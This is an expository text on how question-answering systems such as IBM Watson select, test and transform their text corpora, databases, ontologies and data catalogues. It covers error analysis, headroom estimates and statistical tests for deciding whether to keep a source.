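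The work again relied on questions that someone else had written. The American College of Physicians, a professional body for specialists in internal medicine, runs Doctor's Dilemma, a yearly competition for medical trainees. Its questions resemble *Jeopardy!* clues. In one, contestants must name the gene whose mutations cause familial adenomatous polyposis, an inherited bowel disease, and the answer is the APC gene. In another, they must identify a syndrome with joint pain, abdominal pain, a raised purple rash and signs of kidney inflammation, and the answer is Henoch-Schönlein purpura.

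IBM trained Watson on 5,000 of these questions. William Hersh, a researcher in medical information retrieval, wrote about the experiment on The Health Care Blog and named four of the sources:

- *ACP Medicine*, a textbook of internal medicine.
- The *Merck Manual*, a general reference work on diagnosis and treatment.
- PIER, a collection of guidelines and summaries of evidence.
- MKSAP, a study guide with which doctors test their own knowledge.

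All the books except the *Merck Manual* are associated with the college that runs the competition. They were a sensible choice for this test, since the questions and the books reflect similar ideas of what a trainee should know. For the same reason, a good score is weaker evidence of how well the system would answer questions doctors ask at work.

IBM tested Watson on 188 further questions from the competition. The main measure was recall at 10, the share of questions for which a correct answer was among Watson's top ten. The baseline system scored 0.49, or about 92 questions. With all of IBM's medical changes and training, Watson scored 0.77, or about 145. Hersh also describes this result as 77% of Watson's answers being correct, which is misleading because at most one of the ten answers can be right if a question has one correct answer.

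With 188 questions, the margin of error is about 7 points on the first score and 6 on the second. The 28-point gain is too large to be chance, but it reflects three kinds of change. IBM added medical texts, trained the ranking on medical questions, and gave the software new functions, including use of UMLS, a large medical vocabulary. Hersh gives only the first and last scores, so the contribution of each change is unknown. Retraining could have moved some correct answers from fifteenth place into the top ten without any new text. A run with the medical texts but the old ranking and software would have helped separate the effects.

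Hersh also typed the three sample questions from IBM's paper into Google, and the correct answer came up at the top of the results each time. Three questions are far too few to compare the systems, but they suggest that some of the competition's questions were easy to look up.

### When no single document has the answer

A quiz question usually asks for one fact, which one passage can supply. But doctors often have to start from a description of a patient, as did Watson for Oncology, IBM's later system for recommending cancer treatments. *WatsonPaths* (Lally, Bagchi and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a 32-year-old woman with diabetes and failing kidneys. Her blood is low in hemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen, but her red blood cells are of normal size. The question is what is wrong with her.

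The answer is a deficiency of the hormone erythropoietin, and reaching it takes several facts. Low hemoglobin indicates anemia. Anemia with red cells of normal size is called normocytic, and a lack of erythropoietin is one of its causes. The kidneys produce erythropoietin, so a patient with failing kidneys is at risk of a deficiency. Each of these facts may be in a different book. A team that checks only for final answers will count this question as covered once any text mentions erythropoietin deficiency, even if the corpus lacks one of the other facts.

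Lally and colleagues built a system that breaks such a case into smaller questions, asks Watson each one and combines the answers. A team checking a corpus for a system like this would have to measure how well the corpus covers the smaller questions.

When the questions come from an exam, the obvious texts to try are the books that candidates study. *Augmenting Black-box LLMs with Medical Textbooks for Biomedical Question Answering*, a 2023 paper, uses 51 textbooks from MedQA, a set of exam questions from the United States, mainland China and Taiwan. The textbooks are official preparation material for medical licensing exams and contain fewer than 350,000 paragraphs, while Wikipedia has millions.

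*What Disease does this Patient Have?* (2020), the paper that introduced MedQA, had already tested how much evidence a search could find for these questions. For random samples of 100 questions, two doctors read the top 25 paragraphs that a search program had retrieved for each question and judged whether they contained enough evidence to answer it. For most of the US questions, nearly all of which describe a patient, they found none. The search did well only on the exam from mainland China, where a much larger share of the questions ask for a single piece of knowledge.

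The doctors' check measures what a team needs to know much more closely than a count of titles does. With 100 questions, its margin of error can reach about 10 percentage points, which is small enough to reveal a serious problem. But it cannot show whether the books lacked the evidence or the search missed it. A language model could now do much of this reading, so a team could check thousands of questions and have doctors verify a sample of the model's judgments.

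Language models also make it harder to measure what a corpus contributes, because they can answer many questions without one. *Taking the PULSE of Medical Reasoning* (2026) tests a method in which a model looks up information only at the steps where it seems to need it. A pilot with about 160,000 textbook passages and 500 questions from the medical journal *JAMA* failed. To find out whether the corpus was a poor match for the questions, the researchers ran a second experiment with StatPearls, a collection of medical reference articles, and 600 MedQA questions. Because they changed both the texts and the questions, comparing the two experiments cannot show whether the textbooks were unsuitable or the *JAMA* questions were harder.

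In the second experiment, the system retrieved nothing for 230 of the 600 questions, so no choice of corpus could have changed its answers to those. To measure what a corpus adds to such a system, a team has to run the same model on the same questions with and without the corpus and compare the scores.

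## Choosing databases, data catalogues and ontologies

Besides texts, a question-answering system can make use of databases, ontologies and data catalogues, and each does a different job.

A database of facts can supply an answer directly. For one *Jeopardy!* clue, contestants had to name the two states a traveler could be reentering by crossing Florida's northern border. Software can turn the clue into a query for the states that border Florida to the north, and a geographical database returns Georgia and Alabama.

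An ontology helps a system check whether an answer is the right kind of thing. If a clue asks for a country and one candidate answer is Mozart, the software can find in the ontology that musicians are people and that no person is a country.

A data catalogue helps people or software find datasets. A team that needs brain scans of people with Alzheimer's disease could use a catalogue to find out who holds such scans and how to request them, but the catalogue itself contains no scans.

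### How often Watson could look up an answer

According to Ferrucci and colleagues, Watson could answer fewer than 2% of clues simply by looking up the answer in a database, because the clues describe so many relations in so many wordings that the relations were hard to recognize. For a few kinds of answer, such as US presidents, Watson could instead take every name on a fixed list as a candidate.

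Better software for recognizing relations would have had limited benefits. The team measured how often the relations in Freebase, a large public database of facts, occurred in 20,000 clues, and found that no small group dominated. Even if Watson had recognized nearly every case of the most frequent relations, it could have helped with at most about 25% of clues.

The team also compared two simple systems, one that only searched text and one that only used a database. The text system searched for the words of the clue, took the titles of the matching documents as candidate answers, and used the search engine's scores as its confidence. The database system identified the people, places and things named in the clue and looked for entries related to them. When both had to answer every clue, the text system got more right, but its confidence scores did little to separate right answers from wrong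 ones. The database system's confidence was more reliable when it recognized the names and found a match, but its performance fell quickly as it had to answer more of the clues. Watson needed both the text system's coverage and the database system's reliable confidence.

Databases also helped Watson indirectly. *Semantic Web Technology in Watson*, a tutorial by IBM researchers, explains that links between Wikipedia articles and database entries gave the team examples for training software to recognize names and relations in text. For instance, if a database records that an actor appeared in a film, a sentence that names both probably expresses that relation and can serve as a training example.

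Language models have made it much easier to turn a question into a database query. *A Human-in-the-Loop, LLM-Centered Architecture for Knowledge-Graph Question Answering* (2026) tested them on a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between things. Two models wrote correct queries for all nine prepared questions, eleven others managed seven or eight, and one managed five, though some queries took a second or third attempt. The gaps between the models widened when the researchers tried five questions from domain experts on a graph about hyenas in Ngorongoro, Tanzania, although five questions are too few to rank the models.

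### Checking the type of an answer

IBM's team began with a common method that used a fixed list of types, such as city or animal. Software labels the names in the corpus with these types in advance. When a question arrives, the system works out which type it asks for and considers only names with that label. Welty, Murdock and colleagues explain in *A Comparison of Hard Filters and Soft Evidence for Answer Typing* why the team gave up this method. Their list had more than 100 types, which was large for the time, but it covered fewer than half of the clues. About one in eight new clues used a type word the team had never seen.

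The method also lost answers to clues that the list did cover. The system had to recognize the type in the clue, and the right answer had to have the right label in the corpus. Each of these succeeded about 70% of the time:

$$0.70 \times 0.70 = 0.49$$

Watson would therefore have discarded about half of the right answers before comparing any evidence. The team moved the check to the scoring stage instead. Watson first found candidates of any type, and then more than ten programs scored how well each candidate fitted the type word in the clue. A positive score counted for the candidate, a negative score counted against it, and zero meant the fit was unknown.

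Welty and colleagues tested both approaches on 3,500 unseen clues. They ran the full system and a reduced version whose only evidence scorers were the type checks.

| Use of type information | Accuracy, full Watson | Accuracy, reduced version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.5% | 50.0% |
| Fixed list, as a filter | 55.3% | 45.9% |
| Same fixed list, as a score | 67.9% | 53.8% |
| All type sources, as scores | 70.4% | 58.5% |

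Using the same list of types as a filter lowered Watson's accuracy by about 10 percentage points, while using it as a score raised accuracy by about 2. A filter permanently removes any answer it wrongly rejects, but other evidence can outweigh a wrong score. The researchers say they could not demonstrate the advantage of scoring until Watson's accuracy reached about 50%, because earlier versions had too little other evidence to correct a mistake about an answer's type. A filter may therefore be a reasonable choice for a weak system.

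### Why Watson used several type systems

Each type-checking program depended on its own source and set of types. Ferrucci and colleagues found that making all the programs share one set of types worked less well than letting each program translate the word in the clue into its own types. A single system would have had to reconcile YAGO, an ontology with more than 100,000 types, with the categories that Wikipedia's volunteers create as they go. Separate programs can also fail on different clues. For example, one clue called a horror film a "scarefest". A formal ontology is unlikely to contain that word, but another program might match it from its use in text.

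*Leveraging Community-Built Knowledge for Type Coercion in Question Answering* (Kalyanpur, Murdock and colleagues, 2011) describes how the YAGO program worked. It matched a candidate answer to a Wikipedia article and looked up the article's types in DBpedia. These types were often very narrow, such as companies established in 1898, so the program moved up the hierarchy to a general type such as company. It then looked for the clue's type word in YAGO. That word could be ambiguous. In *Jeopardy!* clues, "star" meant a film star about 75% of the time and an astronomical object otherwise. Finally, the program compared the two types, giving 1 for a match, 0.5 for two types under the same parent, and −1 for types that exclude each other.

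YAGO did not record which types exclude each other, so the team added this information. There were too many pairs among the 100,000 types to check by hand, so the team wrote about 200 rules for types near the top of the hierarchy, such as the rule that no person is a country or other political territory. Software then derived more than 100,000 further exclusions from these rules, including that no musician is a country.

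The YAGO program was not very accurate by itself. The team judged by hand whether candidates matched the type words in 1,615 clues, and the program agreed with 76.9% of nearly 26,000 judgments. A program that always answered "no" would have scored 67%, because most candidates were of the wrong type. YAGO still raised the full system's accuracy from 65.6% to 68.6% on 3,508 clues. Wikipedia's categories alone raised it to 67.1%, and its lists alone to 67.4%. The three separate gains add up to 6.3 points, but using all three sources together raised accuracy by only 3.4 points, to 69.0%, because much of what each source contributed was also available from the others.

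This overlap makes it hard to predict what a new database will add. IBM researchers also built a type checker on several linked databases, including the film database IMDb and the music database MusicBrainz, with an ontology designed for *Jeopardy!*. The checker had no effect on Watson's accuracy, and the team left it out.

### How an ontology limits medical questions

The medical version of Watson used the Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), which the US National Library of Medicine maintains. One part, the Metathesaurus, combines many medical vocabularies and groups names with the same meaning, so that "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" map to one concept. Another part, the Semantic Network, sorts concepts into broad types, such as diseases, symptoms and anatomical structures.

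Lally and colleagues used UMLS in their system for answering questions about patients. In their example, a woman has diabetes, failing kidneys and a hemoglobin concentration of 9 g/dL. The software extracts the substance, number and unit, looks up the normal range, and records "low hemoglobin", which it can match to a medical concept. It then uses a medical ontology to choose questions for Watson, such as what type 1 diabetes causes.

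Converting the measurement to a concept makes it easier to search for but discards the number. A hemoglobin reading of 11 g/dL is also low for a woman and would lead to the same concept as a reading of 6. The difference may not matter much for finding the cause of her anemia, but it is crucial for deciding whether she needs a blood transfusion, and a system that keeps only the concept cannot recover the number from any textbook.

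The types and relations in the ontology also determine which questions the system generates. Suppose a patient has low hemoglobin and failing kidneys, and the system looks for the causes of symptoms and test results but not of diseases. If its ontology lists anemia as a disease, it will trace the low hemoglobin to anemia and stop one step short of the right answer, erythropoietin deficiency. If the designers let it look for the causes of diseases too, it can continue, but it will have many more questions to work through. It may also need a relation besides "causes" to look up what an organ produces, because the fact that kidneys produce erythropoietin links the patient's failing kidneys to her anemia.

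Lally and colleagues tried to keep some of the details that a concept's name leaves out. Medical students marked findings in patient descriptions along with qualifiers, such as when a pain began or where it was. The software learned to find the qualifiers and attach them to the right finding. On new cases it found 65% of what it should have, and 71% of what it found was correct.

Ready-made medical knowledge graphs can have the same weakness. *MedRAG* (2025) criticizes them for lacking the detail needed to tell apart diseases with similar symptoms. Its developers built their own graph from patterns in patient records and had a language model add details about each disease, such as the parts of the body it affects and the activities it limits.

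UMLS remains a common source for medical systems, often combined with others. *Towards Omni-RAG* (2025) adds drug information from the DrugBank database to UMLS concepts. A single concept can have thousands of relations, so the system ranks them before giving any to the language model. In *Injecting Structured Biomedical Knowledge into Language Models* (2026), retrieving facts from UMLS improved the accuracy of Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024, by a relative 6–7% on two sets of biomedical questions. At that rate, an accuracy of 70% would rise to about 75%. Larger and newer models may gain less because they already contain more medical knowledge.

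Someone also has to keep such a resource up to date and check it for bias. *A Comprehensive Survey on Integrating Large Language Models with Knowledge-Based Methods* (2025) notes that UMLS needs regular updates as medicine changes, and that little research covers how systems with language models deal with biases in UMLS data.

### What a data catalogue must record

A team can choose a database only if it knows the database exists. Eliot Siegel, a radiologist at the University of Maryland who worked with IBM on adapting Watson to medicine, complained that medical research databases had no common index. Even those open to anyone had separate web portals that all worked differently. He wanted a standard format in which each database would describe its contents, terms of access, data origin and any peer review.

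Researchers had to apply for access to two of the databases he described. The Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative shared patient data and scans generously, but a committee had to approve each request. The Pediatric Brain Tumor Consortium asked for a written proposal, a list of investigators and a CV, and it considered requests only after publishing the main results of a study. A team needs to know such conditions before it designs a system around the data.

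A useful catalogue entry therefore records at least:

- what the data describe, such as which patients, measurements and years
- who collected the data, how, and whether anyone has checked them
- who may use them, for what purpose and at what price
- the format, the version and the date of the last update

The Data Catalog Vocabulary (DCAT) now has fields for most of this. The World Wide Web Consortium approved the third version of this standard in August 2024. DCAT describes a dataset separately from its files, so one entry can cover both a spreadsheet and a database export of the same data. But publishers can leave many fields empty. The European Union's profile of DCAT requires only a title and a description for a dataset, so an entry can meet the standard without any information about where the data came from.

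Newer standards serve narrower purposes. The EU's regulation on the European Health Data Space, in force since March 2025, will require hospitals and other holders of health data to describe their datasets for public catalogues, though most of its rules on reusing the data apply only from 2029. Croissant, a format that the industry consortium MLCommons released in 2024, describes the contents of data files, such as the columns of a table, so that machine-learning software can load them. An AI agent can search thousands of these descriptions, but it can compare only the details that publishers have filled in. A committee may still decide who gets the data.

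### Ontologies built by people and by software

Experts need a lot of time to write an ontology, so researchers have tried using language models instead. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) reviews earlier studies and concludes that the models do worse than experts but sometimes better than novices. It argues that the models depend on existing writing about a field, since in one study they could not organize well-structured gibberish. *CQ4OE* (2026) gave nine models the questions that each of six existing ontologies should help to answer. The models recovered the vocabulary more reliably than the structure, such as which types belong under which.

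Comparing a new ontology with an expert's doesn't show which of them would improve a system's answers. *What Does an Ontology Catch?* (Orzechowski, Tawfiq and Kosciolek, 2026) measured how well different ontologies caught wrong answers. In the main test, seven language models wrote queries to answer 210 questions from UniProt, a public protein database, with three attempts at each question. A program then checked the answers against one of several ontologies. Experts wrote the one UniProt publishes. The researchers compiled another automatically from patterns in the data, and had Claude Opus 5.5 write others from a summary of the data. For some of these, they replaced the names with meaningless codes, which made it harder for Claude to rely on its memory of the published ontology.

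| Ontology used for the check | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Published by UniProt | 18.9% | 16.8% |
| Compiled from the data | 8.2% | 3.5% |
| Written by Claude from coded names (three versions, average) | 5.0% | 1.8% |
| Written by Claude from real names (three versions, range) | 6.7–43.4% | 3.2–24.3% |

The experts' ontology caught more wrong answers than most of the others, but its flags were hardly more precise than random ones. Most of the false alarms in a sample arose because the database used a term that the ontology did not define. The ontology also contradicted the data in places, such as by requiring decimal numbers for a property whose 139 values were all whole numbers. The mismatch was far worse on a private database of nearly a billion facts, where 94.2% of the facts used a name other than the ontology's own. An ontology written by experts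 can therefore describe a field well without matching a particular database.

The ontology that the researchers compiled from the data had an advantage, because it could not flag any pattern that was common in the same data. Like the experts' ontology, it also could not detect a plausible query that answered the wrong question. Orzechowski and colleagues give the example of a system that is asked who founded Dublin but looks up who was born there. The answer passes every check because the query returns people, and people can be born in cities. When the researchers altered 245 correct queries to look up something different, neither ontology caught any of them.

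False alarms did less harm than one might expect from their number, because a flag only prompted the model to try again. When the experts' ontology flagged an answer and the model was given an explanation of the problem, the models corrected 28.3% of the wrong answers and made 1.0% of the right ones wrong. As with Watson's type scores, the system could overrule a mistaken check.

The researchers also put the ontologies in the models' instructions. Accuracy was 2.1 percentage points higher with the ontology compiled from the data than with the experts' version. But using the same ontology to instruct the models and to check their output weakens the check. The experts' ontology caught fewer errors when it was also in the instructions than when the other one was, probably because the models had already avoided the errors it could reveal.

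Including the original text can matter more than the choice of ontology. In *Ontology Learning and Knowledge Graph Construction*, da Cruz, Tavares and Belo (2025) tested a system with 20 questions about a company's grant application. A language model derived one ontology from the structure of the company's database and another from the application's text, and software built a knowledge graph with each. The system answered 4 questions correctly with the first graph and 3 with the second. When the researchers added passages from the application to the graphs, it answered 18 correctly with either. Ordinary passage search answered 12 correctly. Twenty questions are too few to show which ontology was better, but the improvement from adding the text is too large to be chance.

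Small tests have not shown that any one medical graph is clearly best either. *GraphMERT* (2025) introduces a program that extends an existing "seed" graph with facts from medical texts. On 75 exam questions about diabetes, a system answered 61 correctly with the seed graph, 64 with a graph built by a general language model and 66 with GraphMERT's graph. These differences could easily be due to chance, and the seed graph did best on another set of 61 questions.

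A larger graph can also make answers worse. In *Domain-Specific Knowledge Graphs in RAG-Enhanced Healthcare LLMs*, Anuyah, Kaushik and colleagues (2026) used PubMed, a database of medical research, to build one graph about type 2 diabetes, one about Alzheimer's disease and one about both. Language models improved most consistently when the graph's scope matched the questions, especially with the Alzheimer's graph. Combining graphs often brought in irrelevant facts that lowered accuracy.

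## Finding gaps, adding sources and testing whether they help

Once a system has its first texts and databases, its developers can best find out what else it needs by studying its wrong answers. IBM's team sorted Watson's errors by cause and estimated how much fixing each kind could improve its performance. When the cause was missing text, the team looked for a source that contained it, then compared Watson's candidate answers with and without that source.

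The team had to sort the errors first because a new source helps with only some of them. A dictionary can fix a source failure by supplying the missing text. It rarely helps with a search failure, where the corpus already contains the answer, unless it states the same fact in words that are easier to match. Its entries may also cause new errors by displacing useful passages from the search results.

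### Telling a missing document from a bad search

IBM later turned the *Jeopardy!* system into a product for companies. Beller, Katz and colleagues (2016), in *Watson Discovery Advisor*, describe how its developers looked for gaps in a customer's corpus. They ran the system on question-answer pairs that they had kept out of its training, and software put each wrongly answered question into one of five classes:

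| Class | What happened to the correct answer |
|---|---|
| No Search Hits | No retrieved passage contains it |
| Unextracted Answers | A retrieved passage contains it, but it did not become a candidate |
| Imperfect Answers | A candidate matches it only in part |
| Correct Answer 2–10 | It is a candidate, ranked second to tenth |
| Correct Answer 11–100 | It is a candidate, ranked 11th to 100th |

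People then divided these classes further by hand. Most classes point to one part of the system, but "No Search Hits" can mean that the document is missing or that the search failed to find it. The software cannot distinguish these cases because it compares the correct answer only with the passages the search returned.

With a few checks, starting with the answer key, a curator can usually find out whether the sources lack an answer. When Beller and colleagues tried the product on questions from Quiz Bowl, an academic quiz competition, it answered "Clayton Act" where the key had "Clayton Antitrust Act". The key also gave Shah Jahan as the Mughal emperor who ruled from 1556 to 1605, although the product had correctly answered Akbar. If the key is wrong or leaves out a common variant of a name, the software may report that the search found nothing when the right answer was in the results.

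If the answer key is right, the curator can search the whole corpus for each name of the answer, together with facts from the question. If a passage answers the question, the document was in the corpus and the system's search missed it. If the curator finds nothing, or only passages that mention the answer without supporting it, the corpus probably has a gap.

Rewording the question can also reveal a fault in the software. One Quiz Bowl question described the War of 1812 in several sentences. The product ranked the right answer seventh, below candidates such as Baltimore, because it had not detected that the answer should be a war. When Beller and colleagues reworded the question as a single sentence, the product ranked the right answer first with 52% confidence, which showed that the corpus already contained enough evidence.

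Source failures can also end up in the other four classes. A retrieved passage may happen to contain the right name without stating the fact the question asks about. The software would then record an extraction or ranking error, although the system needed a text that stated it. The number of questions with no search hits is therefore only a rough guide to how many documents are missing.

Developers of retrieval-augmented systems have built more detailed tools for sorting errors, but these tend to focus on the software. For example, *Doctor-RAG* (2026) distinguishes a sensible search that fails to retrieve the evidence from a misdirected one, such as a search for the wrong person. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Leung, Belbahri and colleagues, 2025) lists 16 types of error and deliberately leaves out faults in the corpus. Standard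 tests encourage this focus. According to *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), which draws on more than 150 papers, missing answers are common in working systems but nearly absent from benchmarks, because benchmark designers assume that the corpus contains the answer.

Software can now do part of the curator's search. *Re:CAP* (Joshi, Bhathena and colleagues, 2026) describes a program developed at the bank JPMorgan Chase that looks for documents a system's search has missed. A language model lists the topics that the system's answer and retrieved documents cover, then writes questions about related topics that they leave out. The program runs these questions through the system's search, and a language model judges whether the results add anything new.

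The researchers checked 123 documents that this program found but three standard searches all missed, even when each returned 500 results. Human annotators judged that 97 added relevant information to the system's original answer. On the public benchmarks, the program cost about 60 cents to two dollars per question.

If the program finds a document, that proves the search failed. If it finds nothing, the document may be missing from the corpus, or the new questions may have missed it too. Joshi and colleagues state that their method measures gaps in retrieval, not in the corpus. A curator could use it to identify many search failures and then examine the remaining questions by hand.

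### Estimating what a fix could gain

After sorting Watson's errors, IBM's researchers estimated how much the whole system would improve if they solved every error of one kind. Ferrucci and Brown call this headroom analysis. The team used it to decide which projects were worth researchers' time, and dropped those with too little expected benefit. The estimates were best cases, since a fix rarely solves every error of its kind.

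Published results from late in the project give an example of such an estimate. In their paper on Watson's searches, Chu-Carroll and colleagues examined the 429 clues, out of 3,344, for which Watson had no correct candidate answer. They attributed roughly three-quarters of these misses to search. In the rest, the search had returned a relevant passage but the software had not extracted the answer, usually because it was a common noun or a verb.

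Watson ranked about 82% of the correct answers it found first. If it did equally well on the missing ones, the headroom would be:

| Error | Clues (approximate) | Possible gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Search did not return the answer | 322 | 7.9 points |
| Software did not extract the answer | 107 | 2.6 points |
| Watson ranked a wrong answer first | 530 | 15.9 points |

The first two figures are probably too high, because an answer that is hard to find may also be hard to support. Ranking had the most room for improvement, but the figures do not measure how hard each problem was to solve or how much new texts could have helped. Chu-Carroll and colleagues did not count missing texts separately in this analysis, and better texts can also improve ranking by supplying evidence. In early 2008, by contrast, about half of the misses had been source failures.

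Beller and colleagues add that an error's importance depends on both the question and the wrong answer given. A company cares more about questions central to its business than about trivia. A customer who asks how many people have been on the moon may forgive "ten" when the correct number is twelve, but not "three pounds". A team could allow for this by giving more weight to important questions and unreasonable answers when it estimates headroom.

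Leung and colleagues' results show how much smaller an actual improvement can be than the potential one. Their system answered 832 of 3,108 English questions incorrectly. Software attributed 560 of these errors to the way the system split documents into passages, retrieved the passages or reordered them. The researchers then split the documents at sentence boundaries instead of a fixed length and gave the language model more passages.

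Errors of these kinds fell from 560 to 246, while errors in writing the answer rose slightly, from 272 to 288. The total fell by 298 to 534, so the changes achieved just over half of the 560 possible corrections. Accuracy rose from 73.3% to 82.8% without any new documents. A team that had bought more texts in response to the original errors might have spent its money on the wrong problem.

The counts for each kind of error are rough. When Leung and colleagues checked 377 errors by hand, the software's label for the stage that caused the error matched theirs only 57.8% of the time. Newer language models may do better. The researchers also measured the improvement on the same questions that had revealed the problems, so the gain on new questions could be smaller.

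### The gaps in Watson's first corpus

While Watson's candidate recall was still low, the team looked for whole classes of clue that Watson failed on, and Chu-Carroll and colleagues name several. Some clues gave a definition and asked for the word, so the team added Wiktionary, a dictionary written by volunteers. The team added Wikiquote for clues that asked contestants to complete a quotation or say where it came from, and several editions of the Bible for clues about biblical details. Watson also did badly on the plots of books and films, so the team added popular books from Project Gutenberg, a free online library of mostly older works. These could help with classic novels but hardly with recent films.

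Counting Wikipedia titles had not revealed these gaps. An encyclopedia can describe a play without reproducing most of its lines, so a system needs the text of the play to answer a clue that quotes a missing line.

Once the team had dealt with these classes, the corpus covered most popular topics. In many of the remaining failures, Watson had texts on the right topic, but they lacked the particular fact in the clue. A specialized collection could not fix such scattered gaps, so the team added general sources, including newswire articles and other encyclopedias, along with more dictionaries and books of quotations.

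### Rewriting sources so that Watson could use them

Adding a text did not guarantee that Watson could find answers in it. Watson's searches worked especially well on documents whose titles name their subject, because the title of a matching article, such as the one on *The Sting*, could be the answer. A news headline such as "DVDs are season's bargains" is seldom the answer to a clue.

An article's title can also help when it appears in the clue. Chu-Carroll and Fan give the example of a clue asking which country Aleksander Kwasniewski became president of in 1995. Articles about countries do not usually list every past president, but the first sentence of the article on Kwasniewski names Poland. Watson could find that sentence by searching only the articles whose titles appeared in the clue.

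Chu-Carroll and Fan compared these searches on 2,000 clues. Ordinary passage search returned text containing the answer for 64.4% of them. Searching for whole articles and looking only at their titles succeeded for 66.5%, with about half as much text to examine. For 209 clues, only this search worked. In the experiment with Wikipedia as the only source, adding the two searches that used titles raised candidate recall from 64.7% to 77.1%.

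The team therefore rearranged other texts to give them useful titles, a process that Chu-Carroll and colleagues call source transformation. They made three sets of documents from Shakespeare's works:

- In one set, each document was a complete work with the title "William Shakespeare".
- In another, each document was a complete work under its own title.
- In the third, each document contained all the lines of one character, with the character's name as the title.

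A clue might quote "To thine own self be true" and ask for the author, the play or the speaker. With the three sets, Watson could find the line in documents titled "William Shakespeare", "Hamlet" and "Polonius". The sets added no facts to the original plays, but they made each likely answer a document title. The team arranged song lyrics in a similar way, by song and by artist. It also split the Bible and other long books into documents of about 40 to 50 kilobytes to make searches faster, keeping paragraphs whole and following chapter divisions where possible.

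Dictionaries needed different changes. Wiktionary had separate entries for "program" and "programme", with differently worded definitions. A clue that combined wording from both would match neither entry well, so the team merged the entries for alternative spellings into one document.

The definitions also lacked the word they defined, which appeared only in the entry's title. Watson could still find the right entry, but the entry had no supporting sentence that contained both the candidate answer and words from the clue. Software therefore turned the definitions into full sentences, so "a set of structured activities" became "A program is a set of structured activities", and adjusted the grammar for plurals and different parts of speech.

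Even then, a good dictionary might have looked useless in a test because of the way Watson originally searched. In their paper on search, Chu-Carroll and colleagues report that long articles crowded out short entries when both were in the same index. The team addressed this by giving short documents their own index and having Watson retrieve the best five from it, along with the best 50 long documents.

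Retrieval-augmented systems can have a similar problem when software splits documents into passages. Leung and colleagues give the example of a question about why the Philippines has so many typhoons. The passage with the answer said that "the country" faces the ocean where 60% of the world's typhoons form, but the search missed it because the passage did not name the Philippines. Adding the subject's name to each passage could prevent such errors, just as adding the defined word to each definition made Watson's dictionary entries more useful.

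The team found most of these transformations by studying Watson's errors by hand. Chu-Carroll and colleagues suggested that software might one day identify the main topics of a text and build documents about them. People would still have to check that the new documents' titles matched what users ask about. For example, collecting Shakespeare's speeches under each character's name helps with questions about who said a line, but not with questions about when Shakespeare wrote the play.

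### What the new sources did for Watson

Chu-Carroll and colleagues tested Watson on 3,508 clues it had not seen to measure the joint effect of acquiring and transforming sources. They used the same software with Wikipedia alone and with all the added sources, which roughly doubled the corpus. Candidate recall, the share of clues for which Watson's candidate answers included the correct one, rose from 77.1% to 84.7%. When the correct answer was among the candidates, Watson ranked it first 78.7% of the time, up from 76.5%.

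Accuracy is the product of these two figures, so it rose from 59.0% to about 66.7%, a gain of 7.7 points. The gain from better coverage is the increase in recall multiplied by the old ranking rate:

$$(0.847 - 0.771) \times 0.765 = 0.058$$

The gain from better ranking is the new recall multiplied by the increase in the ranking rate:

$$0.847 \times (0.787 - 0.765) = 0.019$$

Coverage therefore contributed about 5.8 points and better ranking about 1.9. The split changes slightly, to 6.0 and 1.7 points, if the gain from ranking is calculated first.

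Chu-Carroll and colleagues conclude that the new sources also gave Watson better passages for scoring answers. Even if the newly found answers were easier to rank, that could hardly account for the whole improvement. Recall rose by 7.6 points, so ranking every newly found answer first would have raised accuracy by only about that much, leaving aside any answers that the new texts displaced. The actual gain was at least that large, so Watson had almost certainly started to rank first some answers that it had already found in Wikipedia but placed too low.

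The experiment does not show what any single source contributed, or how much the transformations mattered. The complete works of Shakespeare, for example, might have helped very little in their original form. To measure the effect of the transformations, the researchers would have needed to run the system again with the untransformed versions of the same sources.

### Deciding whether to keep a source

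To decide whether to keep particular new sources, the team ran Watson on the same questions with and without them and compared the candidate answers. It counted a gain when the new text added a correct answer that had been missing from the list, and a loss when a correct answer disappeared and text from the new sources had filled the search results. The team kept the sources if there were more gains than losses.

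Adding a source can make Watson miss an answer because Watson examines only a limited number of search results. Suppose it examines ten passages and the ninth contains the answer. If a new source supplies three passages that share more words with the clue, the useful passage drops to twelfth place and Watson doesn't examine it, although it is still in the corpus.

Murdock and Tesauro explain that looking at individual errors is useful for getting ideas, but that judging a change takes a large enough sample of questions. The team's rule sets no minimum difference between gains and losses, and Chu-Carroll and colleagues do not mention testing whether a difference could be due to chance.

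McNemar's test, a standard method for comparing two versions of a system on the same questions, can provide one. It ignores the questions on which both versions succeed or both fail. If the source makes no real difference, each remaining question is as likely to be a gain as a loss, like a coin toss. With $g$ gains and $l$ losses, the test calculates

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|g-l|-1)^2}{g+l}$$

A larger value means that chance is a less likely explanation. The team's paper does not include its counts, but invented ones show how the test works. With 120 gains and 80 losses, the result is about 7.6 and the p-value is about 0.006. A source with no real effect would produce a difference at least this large, in either direction, only about six times in a thousand. With 45 gains and 40 losses, the p-value is about 0.66, so the difference could easily be chance. With the same 85 changed questions, the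 source would need about 53 gains and 32 losses to reach the usual threshold of 0.05.

Under its rule, the team would accept the source in both examples. If a team tried 20 sources that made no real difference, about half would show more gains than losses by luck, and the team would keep them. Using McNemar's test at the 0.05 level, the team would wrongly keep only about one such source in 40.

The simple rule can still be reasonable when a source costs almost nothing, as with a free book. A source with 45 gains and 40 losses is somewhat more likely to help than to harm, and rejecting every source that lacks strong evidence would lose some useful ones. The standard should be higher for an expensive database that someone must update every month.

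The size of the effect also matters. If the 120 gains and 80 losses came from 3,500 questions, candidate recall would rise by 1.1 percentage points, with a 95% range of about 0.4 to 1.9. The source probably helps, but perhaps not enough to justify a large licence fee.

Testing only the candidate answers misses some of a source's effects. Better ranking accounted for about 1.9 points of Watson's gain in accuracy, yet a source that improved only the ranking would show no gains under the team's rule. A source could also add correct candidates but also add wrong ones that Watson ranks above them. The team could check for both effects by also running McNemar's test on whether Watson's top answer was correct.

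A random sample may also contain too few relevant questions to judge a specialized source. If 1% of clues are about the Bible, a sample of 3,500 would have about 35 such clues, and a new edition might help with only a few. The team could measure the gains on several hundred past clues about the Bible and use a random sample of all clues to look for losses elsewhere. It could then weight the results by how often each kind of clue occurs.

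The test also needs questions that nobody used to choose the source. IBM had thousands of unused clues. A company with only 200 questions might need them all to find its gaps, and would then have to collect more before it could test a new source.

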